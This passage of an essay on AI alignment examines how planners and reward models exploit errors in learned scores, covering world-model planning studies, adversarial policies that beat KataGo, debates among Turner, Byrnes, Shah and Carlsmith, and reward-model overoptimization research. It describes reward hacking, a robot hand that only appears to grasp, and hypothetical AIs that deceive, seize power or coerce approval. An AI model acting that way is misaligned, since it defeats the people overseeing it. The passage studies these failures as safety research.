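Newer world models often predict the features that an image network extracts from a scene, not the pixels themselves. Tian and colleagues tested whether longer searches through such models produce better plans. In their Wall task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms. They ran the cross-entropy method on 148 problems and carried out its current plan in a simulator after every round.

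The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans were getting ever closer to the goal. At round 30, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from some earlier round had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

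They also measured how much of the predicted difference in score between two candidate plans carried over to their true scores. On Wall, 85% carried over in round 10 of the search but only 44% in round 20, which is why more planning did harm. In the example with normal errors, the share stays at one half however long the search goes on.

Unlike the classifier pictures, the bad plans had predicted outcomes that resembled the training data. On Wall, the predicted end of every failing plan but one was as close to the training data as a real video frame is. The best of several scores based on the model's predictions separated failing plans from successful ones with an accuracy of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So checking whether the predicted outcome looks typical would have missed most of the failing plans.

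The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. The stored positions changed half as fast as the agent moved in the video, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on ordinary test data was normal, so it did not reveal the problem. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans succeeded 82% of the time, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%.

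Another repair leaves the model and the labels unchanged. A small network infers which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 76%. The same check doesn't work on an optimized picture of a cat, because a picture doesn't come with a list of the actions that supposedly produced it.

The choice of planner also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares the cross-entropy method with a planner that follows gradients through the world model, as image optimizers do through a classifier. In a maze task, the gradient planner's predicted distance to the goal shrank while the real distance did not. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding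 that the cross-entropy method lost no problems in that maze, but the losses on Wall show that avoiding gradients doesn't solve the problem in every task.

### Go programs with perfect predictions and a faulty score

In the board game Go, a program can predict the result of each move exactly, because it knows the rules. It has to learn which moves are worth considering and how good a position is. Go therefore comes close to isolating errors in how the program scores positions.

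KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. According to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat this opponent. It wins by letting KataGo surround a small group of the opponent's stones with a ring, and then surrounding the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

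Looking further ahead does not fully protect the Go program KataGo from adversarial attack. Its search visits possible future positions, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. According to the changelog of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack can still win when KataGo uses ten million visits per move, and a member of the team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

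Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already adopted one of them, adding positions from the attack to its training. This stopped the original opponent, but a newly trained one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Another opponent used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones, and won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version using 512 visits.

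Next, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final opponent still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, reports that its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so search protects against some attacks. The third defense used a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

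KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (July 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a match in which the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but had a two-stone head start in the deciding game. A program's average skill can evidently be much higher than its worst-case skill.

FAR.AI considers a more hopeful reading, that such systems fail because they aren't yet intelligent enough. KataGo is known to be bad at positions that require careful counting, and a system that really understood Go might have no such gaps. The ring attack fits this reading fairly well, since a novice can learn to defend against it in a short lesson. But KataGo, trained on thousands of examples, learned to handle only variations close to those it had seen.

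Go differs from the case of an AI with values because an opponent searched for KataGo's mistakes, while KataGo's own search worked to avoid them. An AI that plans how to arrange the world may have no opponent, but if its grader overrates some reachable outcome, its own planning favors that outcome.

### Planning by diffusion

If searching hard through a model is the problem, a planner could draw plausible plans from a model instead. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built such a planner, called Diffuser. It is a diffusion model that produces whole plans instead of pictures, and it refines all the actions and predicted states of a plan together. Apart from some approximations, it draws a plan τ with a probability proportional to

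p(τ) × e^(r(τ))

where p(τ) is how probable the plan is according to the training data, and r(τ) is its predicted total reward. This is Cannell's combination of a general model and a score, applied to actions.

In three mazes, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. MPPI, a conventional planner, scored between 5 and 33 even though it used the mazes' exact dynamics. Model error can't explain that difference, so part of Diffuser's advantage was better long-range planning. In block-stacking tasks, where a perfect performance scores 100, Diffuser averaged 54, compared with 8 for the better of two methods that don't plan with a model. On simulated walking and running, Diffuser did about as well as the best existing methods.

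Janner and colleagues also put the same diffusion model inside MPPI, which searched through it as an ordinary world model, and the combination did no better than random. The model was the same, so much of the good behavior came from the method of search, as with Fort and Whitaker's pictures.

Diffuser can also go a little beyond its data. After training only on straight paths, it could join two of them into a V-shaped one. This mildly supports the hope that a planner can reach unfamiliar futures made of familiar parts. But in the maze and block tasks, people had specified the goal correctly, so those tasks tested whether Diffuser could keep its plans feasible. They didn't test what it would do with a grader that gives high scores to feasible but terrible plans.

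### What reality rules out

An image optimizer can set every pixel directly, whereas a planner can only choose actions, whose results depend on the real world. This difference makes many of the failures above less alarming. When the planner on Wall exploited its model, the agent ended up on the wrong side of a wall. It didn't create a bizarre world that scored perfectly, because its actions could not produce the outcome it had predicted. An AI that kept acting on mistaken predictions would be incompetent and so unlikely to rearrange much of the world.

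Even among physically possible outcomes, there may be many that a learned model misjudges. An opponent in Go can only make legal moves, which is far more restrictive than choosing pixels, but one still steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. A more powerful agent can also reach more outcomes. It could not create fireballs that vanish when it sidesteps, but it could produce mannequins, faces wired into permanent smiles, or comfortable, empty lives.

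### What experience corrects

An agent that acts can compare what happens with what it predicted. Even without learning anything, it can plan again from wherever it ends up. On Wall, the usual procedure stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and then lets the agent plan again. The agent succeeded on 88% of problems by the second plan. Replanning works only if the agent can recover from its first mistake, which isn't possible after a lost game of Go or human extinction.

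The agent can also retrain its model on the results of its plans, as Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder tasks. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient planner's plans in a simulator, added the actual outcomes to the training data, and trained the model further. Success rose from 68% to 88% in the maze task but didn't improve in the Wall or block-pushing tasks. Adversarial training, the usual defense for image classifiers, raised success to between 92% and 98% on all three.

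If experience eventually made every prediction exact, though, the planner would choose the plan whose real outcome, z, has the highest score, s(z). Observing z reveals any error in the prediction of z, but not that s(z) is too high, because the agent scores the real outcome with the same s it used for the predicted one. For example, if Yudkowsky's machine predicts ten billion wired smiles and then counts ten billion, it finds no error to correct.

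The earlier arithmetic shows how this affects the choice of plan. Suppose true values, prediction errors and scoring errors are independent and standard normal. Among a million plans, the highest estimate is about 8.4 on average, and each of the three contributes 2.8. Removing the prediction errors raises the chosen plan's expected true value to 3.4, but its expected scoring error also rises to 3.4, because the planner selects more strongly for it. If the scoring errors were heavy-tailed, exact predictions would bring almost no gain in true value. They would mainly make the agent better at bringing about whichever outcome its grader most overrated.

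Experience can correct a grader if something outside the grader eventually shows whether it was right. In Go, the result of each game provides that check, yet KataGo's judgment of positions still had a serious flaw after training on the results of millions of games. No comparable final result shows how much flourishing a life or a civilization contained.

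## How a value could attach to a concept

Every planner discussed so far had a score and searched for plans that scored well. An AI might instead learn "flourishing" as one of many concepts in its world model, and only later start giving that concept weight in its choices. This could happen in more than one way, and which errors in the concept cause harm depends on how it happens.

### Two agents and a plan to print pictures

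Take two AIs with the same world model and the same concept of flourishing. The activation agent picks the plan whose contemplation most activates that concept. Write m(a) for the agent's internal activity while it thinks about plan a, and c for how strongly the concept is active within it. The agent looks for the plan with the highest

c(m(a))

The outcome agent picks the plan that it predicts will leave the most people flourishing. It predicts the outcome f(a), goes through everything in that outcome, and counts whatever passes a test t:

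N(a) = sum of t(i) over every thing i in f(a)

where t(i) is 1 if the agent judges i to be a flourishing person, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each AI has to choose between two plans. One is to cover the world, farmland included, with vivid pictures of happy people. The other is to build clinics and schools. With some invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| | Pictures | Clinics and schools |
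|---|---|---|
| Activation of "flourishing" while the agent considers the plan | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Predicted number of flourishing people | 0 | 6 billion |

The activation agent prints the pictures because thinking about laughing families activates the concept strongly. Thinking about clinics activates it less, since that mostly involves drains, vaccines and payrolls. The agent knows that the pictures aren't people and can't feed anyone, but this knowledge affects its choice only if it weakens the activation, and the agent can keep the activation high by focusing on the pictures. Fort and Whitaker's image search went wrong in a similar way when it wrote the prompt's words into the picture.

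The outcome agent builds the clinics, because its world model predicts that the pictures would leave nobody alive to flourish.

However, the outcome agent also learned its test t, which is the activation of a concept, applied to one thing at a time. If the test wrongly passes smiling mannequins that can hold a conversation, the agent may build them by the billion. It rejected the pictures only because its world model represents a picture as a picture. This keeps it from pursuing things that are merely associated with flourishing, but not things that its test wrongly counts as flourishing people.

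### Turner's argument that values steer the search

In several posts from 2022, Alex Turner argued that a value doesn't have to withstand this kind of search. He imagined a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy "evaluation-child" and the second "value-child".

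At first, both boys do their schoolwork. But as evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns how his mother rates plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. Once he is far smarter, he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at the right angle, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for such scribbles, because they don't involve hard work.

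Turner calls evaluation-child's way of thinking "grader-optimization". The activation agent thinks this way too, with its own concept as the grader.

A value, as Turner uses the word, is an influence on decisions that operates in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules. One makes them reach for candy when they see it, another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry and it seems obtainable, and a third makes them salivate when they hear the word. If they lost the third rule, they would still value candy. The rules don't rank every possible future, so Turner thinks it makes no literal sense to ask which future maximizes them. He accepts that a search for whatever activated the candy rules most would probably find a freakish input that has little to do with candy. But that wouldn't show that the person didn't care about candy, since nothing in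 the person runs that search.

On this account, values use the world model and the planner to change the world, and nothing in the agent searches for inputs that fool its values. Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will avoid such inputs. If an AI that wants diamonds simulated a malign superintelligence in detail, the simulation might persuade it that some useless plan makes lots of diamonds. The AI can predict that running the simulation would lead to few real diamonds, so it thinks about better manufacturing methods instead.

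Part of this argument is that sensible agents consider fewer and more ordinary plans. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the estimate for the best-looking plan is about 3.4 too high on average when the agent considers a million plans, but only about 0.8 too high when it considers five.

Turner accepts that value-child could still be fooled by someone who controlled what he saw. One of an agent's values can also lead it to misapply another. For example, a person who wants luxury might consider buying a golden laptop and justify it by stressing that the purchase would stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner expects this second problem to disappear in agents smart enough to resolve such conflicts between their values.

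### Whether value-child escapes the problem

Steven Byrnes replied that he thought Turner was really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates. Such graders don't account for warning signs like a plan's "sketchiness", and they must grade an enormous range of strange plans. A grader could instead consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and take a weighted average of those that match. Losing a few patterns would not destroy it, just as losing the salivating rule would not destroy a love of candy.

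Byrnes also thought that Turner had hidden the conflict by leaving the programmer out of the story. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds, and the AI's idea of a diamond is slightly different from the programmer's. When the AI finds an unusual way to make what it considers diamonds, it will think the plan is a great idea, even though the programmer will see it as an exploit. The AI has no reason to avoid the plan, because by its own standards it isn't being fooled.

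After talking with Byrnes, Turner wrote that their apparent disagreement came from his own unclear writing. He had used "grader-optimization" to mean only that the grader's output is the agent's main or only goal. A person would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but isn't a grader-optimizer.

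Another comment under Turner's posts explains the difference by where an agent's goals are in its world model. They can be in the part that represents diamonds, or in the part that represents the agent's own machinery for rating plans. Almost by definition, people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a hedonist makes plans in order to have the feeling. This describes well how the outcome agent and the activation agent differ, but the difference tells us little about whether the agent's concept of a diamond matches what we mean by a diamond.

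Rohin Shah pressed this last problem hardest. He agreed that an AI with good values would be safe, but asked how anyone would give it those values. During training, people might reward the AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. The AI could then come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz. Turner had stressed that values do the optimizing, and Shah thought this was why a wrong value would be so dangerous.

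Shah also described a case in which the AI starts with the right value. It runs vast fleets of diamond factories, so even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a lot. One proposed change would save energy but leave some impurities in the stones, so the AI has to decide how impure a stone can be and still be a diamond. Its search for efficiency keeps leading it to borderline cases like this, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. Another commenter replied that an AI devoted to diamonds would see this danger and guard against it. For example, it might accept stones of 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again.

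That reply is fairly convincing for diamonds, which have a chemical formula, but much less so for flourishing, because to guard the boundary of that concept, an AI would first have to know where the boundary is.

It is also unclear how little value-child would search. Turner wrote pseudocode for an agent that makes diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, and keeps the first one that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, until it can't find an improvement. Shah thought this looked like what Turner had warned against. Turner answered that the agent aims at diamonds and not at its own high ratings, but Shah still could not find a definition that sorted the cases as Turner did.

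Shah's doubt seems right about selection. A thousand rounds of five changes come to about 5,000 plans. If these behaved like independent draws in the example with normal errors, the final plan's estimate would be about 2.6 too high, which is much closer to the result for a million plans than to the result for five. Turner's argument does show that an AI doesn't have to care about something the way the activation agent does. But value-child is protected by his ability to recognize when a plan would fool him, and he can't recognize a mistake that is part of his own concept.

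### Making an AI a fan of human flourishing

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes a way to give an AI such a value directly. The plan is for a hypothetical AI that learns much as a brain does. Its world model produces thoughts, and another part learns to give each thought a value, which makes the thought attractive or repellent.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who learns that someone they hugely admire loves the moon. Suddenly the moon seems wonderful to them. They gaze at it more, collect moon-themed trading cards, and might volunteer for a lunar mission. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, they would try hard to stop it. The only thing that changed in their head was the value of one concept. He points out that this is an odd thing to change, because actions and states of the world can be good or bad, but it is hard to say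 what it means for "the moon" to be good.

In his simplified model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its pieces:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is the value of the first piece and w₁ is how much of the thought is about it. Suppose "the moon" has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of zero. If half of a thought about a moon poster is about the moon, the thought has a value of 5. The thought of the moon exploding is different, because in it the moon is first present and then absent. Byrnes thinks a brain would give that thought a negative value.

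The plan is to do the same with "human flourishing". An AI that has read and heard a lot of human language will have learned this concept, if only to understand people who use the phrase. Engineers would find the corresponding internal activity and assign it an extremely high value, perhaps with everything else set to zero. The AI would then be a fan of human flourishing, and Byrnes hopes it would be as upset by the end of flourishing as the moon fan would be by the end of the moon.

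However, the moon fan's trading cards show how this could go wrong. The cards appeal to the fan because thinking about them involves thinking about the moon, and a plan to fill the world with pictures of happy people could appeal to Byrnes's AI for the same reason. Thinking about that plan would also involve thinking about the end of real flourishing, which should repel the AI. The formula alone doesn't determine whether the pictures or the end of flourishing would have the stronger effect, since that depends on how much of the thought is about each.

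Engineers might also pick out the wrong concept. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch YouTube and recording what is active in it when someone says "human flourishing". But that activity might represent a person saying the words, or saying them in a YouTube video, rather than flourishing itself. An AI that valued this would want more talk about flourishing, whether or not anyone flourished. Byrnes proposes checking when the activity occurs and what it connects to before changing the value attached to it. He also thinks it is especially important for the AI to learn that the real world is real and that videos are not, which might require training it in a robot body.

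Byrnes thinks the AI wouldn't just deceive itself into believing that everyone was flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't arrange to believe that a paper circle on their ceiling is the moon, because they judge that plan by their present values, under which a paper circle is worthless. A commenter objected that people do this sort of thing all the time. Some bodybuilders inject an oil that makes their arms bigger but not stronger, and people who value harmony often avoid the arguments that would bring it about. The commenter argued that if all you can perceive of the moon is a white disc, you can only care about a white disc.

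Byrnes answered that people can value things they can't see, and that a bodybuilder who wants huge arms isn't mistaken about what he wants. That answer seems right when the person already has a good concept of the moon. The commenter's point is stronger for flourishing, where the AI may be unable to perceive the difference between a good life and one that only looks good.

Byrnes admitted that he could predict little about the result. He described the concept of human flourishing as a "not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations". The AI might stop people from changing themselves in ways they want, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for "human flourishing". It would also have to attach some value to useful steps such as recharging its battery, and on reflection it might start to value those steps for their own sake. As it learned more, the associations in the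 bundle might no longer go together, and the AI would decide which to keep in a way nobody controlled. Byrnes still thought it plausible that the result would be much better than the world today, though he knew of no plan that he thought could produce the best possible future.

### Why Byrnes became more pessimistic

By 2025, Byrnes saw his plan as one side of a dilemma. If an AI's desires keep adjusting to its rewards, they will eventually fit those rewards too well, including any loopholes. An AI rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to get their approval. His plan avoids this by setting one desire and protecting it from further change. But the AI still has to keep learning about the world, and this changes the concept the desire is attached to, so he compared the plan to building on shifting sand.

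A problem arises when an AI considers something so new that it fits some associations of "flourishing" very well and others badly. A person can imagine the case from different angles and notice how they feel about it, because their social instincts keep supplying reactions that don't depend on the word. Byrnes's AI has no such instincts. He thought it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value attached, and so become indifferent to people.

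Byrnes also gave a reason why his original plan had seemed better than it was. "Flourishing" is partly a word for "good", much as saying that a cook "seasons" a dish with salt but "contaminates" it with nutmeg expresses approval of one and disapproval of the other. When you ask whether some strange future contains human flourishing, you consult your whole moral sense, and you will probably say yes if the future seems good to you. The concept therefore seems to extend reliably to any new case, because you use your own moral judgment each time. An AI that has only learned which things people call flourishing can't use that judgment.

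This is a strong objection to much of people's confidence in such concepts. It also means even a perfect record of how people have used the word would not be enough, because part of its meaning is a judgment they have yet to make.

One possible solution is to choose a concept with clearer boundaries. Byrnes doesn't know of one that would stay clear in every future the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

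Byrnes distinguishes this problem from the one that the classifier pictures illustrate, which is an AI maximizing a reward function learned from data. He expects such an AI to kill everyone and fill the galaxy with something as strange as those pictures. People disagree more about what happens when a concept is applied to new cases. Some expect a similar catastrophe, while others expect philosophical mistakes or a future that is good but falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans toward expecting catastrophe, partly because he thinks many of our ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that won't hold up under a better understanding of the world, but he admits that he has no crisp argument for this.

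Some commenters thought he was underrating present-day models. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. The commenter also thought that much of human morality comes from culture and argument anyway, since for most of history people's social instincts let them live alongside slavery without objecting. The commenter would rather have the world run by something with Claude's morality than by a randomly chosen person.

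Another commenter guessed that if Byrnes spent a day judging possible futures, his verdicts would be closer to those of Claude 4 Opus than to those of most people. The commenter thought that after much longer reflection, most people would probably end up closer to Byrnes than Claude would, but was only 70% confident of this. They added that letting an AI as poorly aligned as Claude 4 Opus control the future would probably still be bad.

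Byrnes had partly anticipated this reply. He argued that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario from a story isn't really new to a language model. A truly new case would be more like showing the modern world to an ancient Egyptian. He agreed that language models as people use them today are basically fine, and credited this to their training on human writing, but he expected later AIs to depend much less on imitating people. He also said the comments had made him wonder whether he had been thinking about the apparent reliability of "flourishing" in the wrong way.

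The commenters have good evidence that a machine can learn to apply moral concepts to cases people describe to it, including many new ones. This makes Byrnes's random or indifferent AI look less likely, at least for AIs built from language models. It is weaker evidence about an AI that searches for the future that best fits a concept, because that AI would apply the concept to cases its search found rather than to cases people chose.

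### A cat classifier can be reliable without a human concept of cats

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, used image classifiers to argue for a more hopeful view. He was responding to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs built with present methods will end up with alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave a world of no value to us.

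Carlsmith accepts that an AI optimizing extremely hard for its long-term goals for the world would produce a roughly valueless world, unless those goals are exactly right or give real weight to something that is. He also accepts that present methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. He concludes that people shouldn't build AIs that optimize the future in this way, and should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, which mainly requires AIs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power.

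Carlsmith thinks strange concepts may be good enough for this purpose. Image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, so they evidently don't recognize cats the way we do. But they can still be reliable on ordinary photographs, including many unlike those they were trained on. He compares two tasks: identifying which pictures in a set contain cats and choosing one of them, and identifying which possible actions fit a common-sense reading of the system's instructions and choosing one of those. If training can make a system reliable at the first task, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't do the same for the second, provided that the training data are accurate and the AI isn't deliberately hiding how it will behave later.

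He illustrates this with an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree on every case in training but differ in some others. If an AI that cared about honesty would be safe, one that cared about schmonesty might be safe too, because the two concepts could also agree on every new case that comes up in practice. People's ideas of honesty differ slightly, and we don't conclude that everyone whose idea differs from ours will betray us.

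Carlsmith thinks it is easier to classify an unfamiliar cat correctly than to produce the most cat-like image possible, because only the second task pushes the concept to its extreme. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action, that action might be odd without involving an attempt to take over the world. Long-term goals are more dangerous because almost any of them gives an AI a reason to seek power.

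Carlsmith isn't sure how to find a system's most cat-like image. When he asked for one directly, he got quite reasonable pictures. But he leans toward searching for the image with the highest score, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. He also wonders what such a search would produce if run on a human brain. The pictures Ponce and colleagues evolved for monkey neurons suggest the result might be quite strange, at least for single neurons.

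His distinction explains how image classifiers can be both useful and easy to fool. But a filter stays free of pressure only if whatever chooses among the remaining options doesn't favor the filter's mistakes. Suppose an AI has a million options for making money, and 10,000 of them are rogue, meaning they involve deceiving or overpowering people. Its filter wrongly passes one rogue option in a thousand, so about ten get through. If the AI chose at random from the roughly 990,000 options that passed, it would choose a rogue one about once in 100,000 times. But if it chooses the most profitable option, and rogue options are always more profitable than honest ones, it will choose a rogue one whenever any get through. If the filter's mistakes are independent, there is a 99.995% chance that at least one will.

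Carlsmith worries that an AI pursuing a long-term goal will find some harmful route that its scruples don't cover. He also doesn't want to make those scruples absolute, because an AI that gave infinite weight to never lying might become obsessed with the smallest chance that something it said was a lie. A commenter on his essay was more pessimistic and expected present training methods to produce scruples that only constrain an AI from outside, while most of its intelligence goes into getting results.

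Part of Carlsmith's answer is to limit what the AI can do. In the example, if the AI had only 100 options and one was rogue, the chance of that option getting through would be 0.1%. So he is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could restrict and check, and which could then help make later AIs safe. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to take power.

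## What maximizing learned scores of good and bad shows in language models

Nobody has built the AIs that Turner, Byrnes and Carlsmith imagined, but researchers can already maximize scores for good and bad in language models. These models are a closer test than image classifiers. They learn mainly by predicting text, a kind of training that might make the best cases of a concept less strange. They also represent abstract concepts. In 2024, Anthropic reported finding patterns of activity in its model Claude 3 Sonnet for bugs in computer code, gender bias in professions and conversations about keeping secrets. Patterns for related things involved similar neurons, so the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to the one for Alcatraz.

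Researchers have driven three quantities in language models to extreme values: the rating a model gives an answer, the preference it states between two options, and the activity of a single concept inside it.

### How a reward model learns to rate answers

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to rate answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Training then adjusts the model until its ratings r predict these choices, usually with the formula

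P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. Developers use the ratings to train another language model to give answers that score highly.

A reward model is a grader built on a model that has learned to predict text, but its rating is a separate output that learns from labeled comparisons. In Li and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments, an output of that kind kept relying on shortcuts even though the same network had learned to predict the text.

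### Rising ratings and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system is optimized too hard for these ratings. (This is the Leo Gao who argued with Cannell about image generators.) Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

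They then maximized the proxy's rating of a language model's answers to ordinary requests, and used the gold model to check how good those answers were. One method, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The other, reinforcement learning, gradually makes highly rated answers more likely. With both methods, the gold rating rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's rating kept rising.

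Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the original ones, which measures how far the answers have moved. If the gold rating R starts at zero, it follows these curves closely:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces those gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than before any optimization. The other curve returns to its starting level only at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

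The fall in quality shows that the proxy's errors were worse than those in the earlier example with a million plans, where a longer search still found better plans. Gao and colleagues think the search went wrong mostly because it reached answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy that had learned this would keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length stopped helping.

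As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly and the quality of the answers reached a higher peak. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization because its answers were better to begin with, but it didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did.

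Gao and colleagues also tried the penalty for drifting from the original answers, which Gao had compared to guidance in image generators. The penalty made training settle earlier, but at any distance from the original answers, the gold rating was no higher with it than without it. They could have got the same benefit by stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

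Collecting fresh feedback during training looks more promising. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages, train a new proxy on fresh feedback for each stage, and α and β stay the same throughout, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a final gold rating that is higher by βd log k. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

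The gold model was built much like the proxies, so they may share mistakes that real people would notice. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want. In earlier work, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball, and a model that perfectly copied the raters' judgments would also have given this a high score.

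### Whether newer reward models hold up better

These results are from 2022, and the models were small by present standards. Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that size helps, but it doesn't show whether any size is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the number of comparisons affects the result, and treats accurate laws as a goal not yet reached.

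Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a rating. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge which pictures people will prefer. With ordinary training on examples, the models memorized, while reinforcement learning with written reasoning carried over better to new cases. But they also found a failure connected with the reasoning that significantly lowered accuracy.

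Better judgment on new cases is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will stay reliable when something searches for its mistakes. KataGo judges ordinary Go positions better than any human, yet an opponent that searched for its mistakes beat it.

### Every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examines what the highest-rated answers look like, which Gao and colleagues' curves of falling quality don't show. The researchers gave ten leading public reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model rate every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Each vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including words, pieces of words, emoji and fragments of code. Since they tried every token, no stronger search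 could find a one-token answer with a higher rating.

The top-rated words were surprisingly sensible. In one small model, they were "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" and "HOPE", in various spellings. "Sonder" is a recently invented word for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own. In another model from the same developer, "freedom" came first, followed by "LOVE" and "LIFE", though ".life", with the dot, came sixth.

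This is some of the best evidence that training on language makes maxima less strange. A person could have given most of these answers, even though the search was as thorough as possible. But it covered at most a quarter of a million options, and there are vastly more possible 224-pixel pictures or plans for the world. The question is also a weak test of the concept. A model can rate "love" highly because people write warmly about it, even if it can't identify which arrangements of the world contain love.

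The lowest ratings are less reassuring. Some models rated fragments of code lowest, and others slurs and words for violence, which is reasonable. But neutral words for minority groups were also among the lowest rated. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared disproportionately in answers that raters had rejected as harmful, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves. If so, the models made the same kind of mistake as the classifier in the tank story, which learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

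Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. They asked the models to rate more than 7,000 of the same things. Two models typically ranked about 78% of pairs in the same order, and a model and the volunteers about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The models ranked the volunteers' top choice, "Universe", 320th on average, and ranked "Black people" 6,591st, compared with about 200th among the volunteers.

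The volunteers weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a slightly different question, so we should expect some disagreement. The disagreement between the models is harder to explain, because developers train all of them to predict what people prefer. A system that maximized one model's ratings would pursue something different from a system that maximized another's.

### What longer answers add

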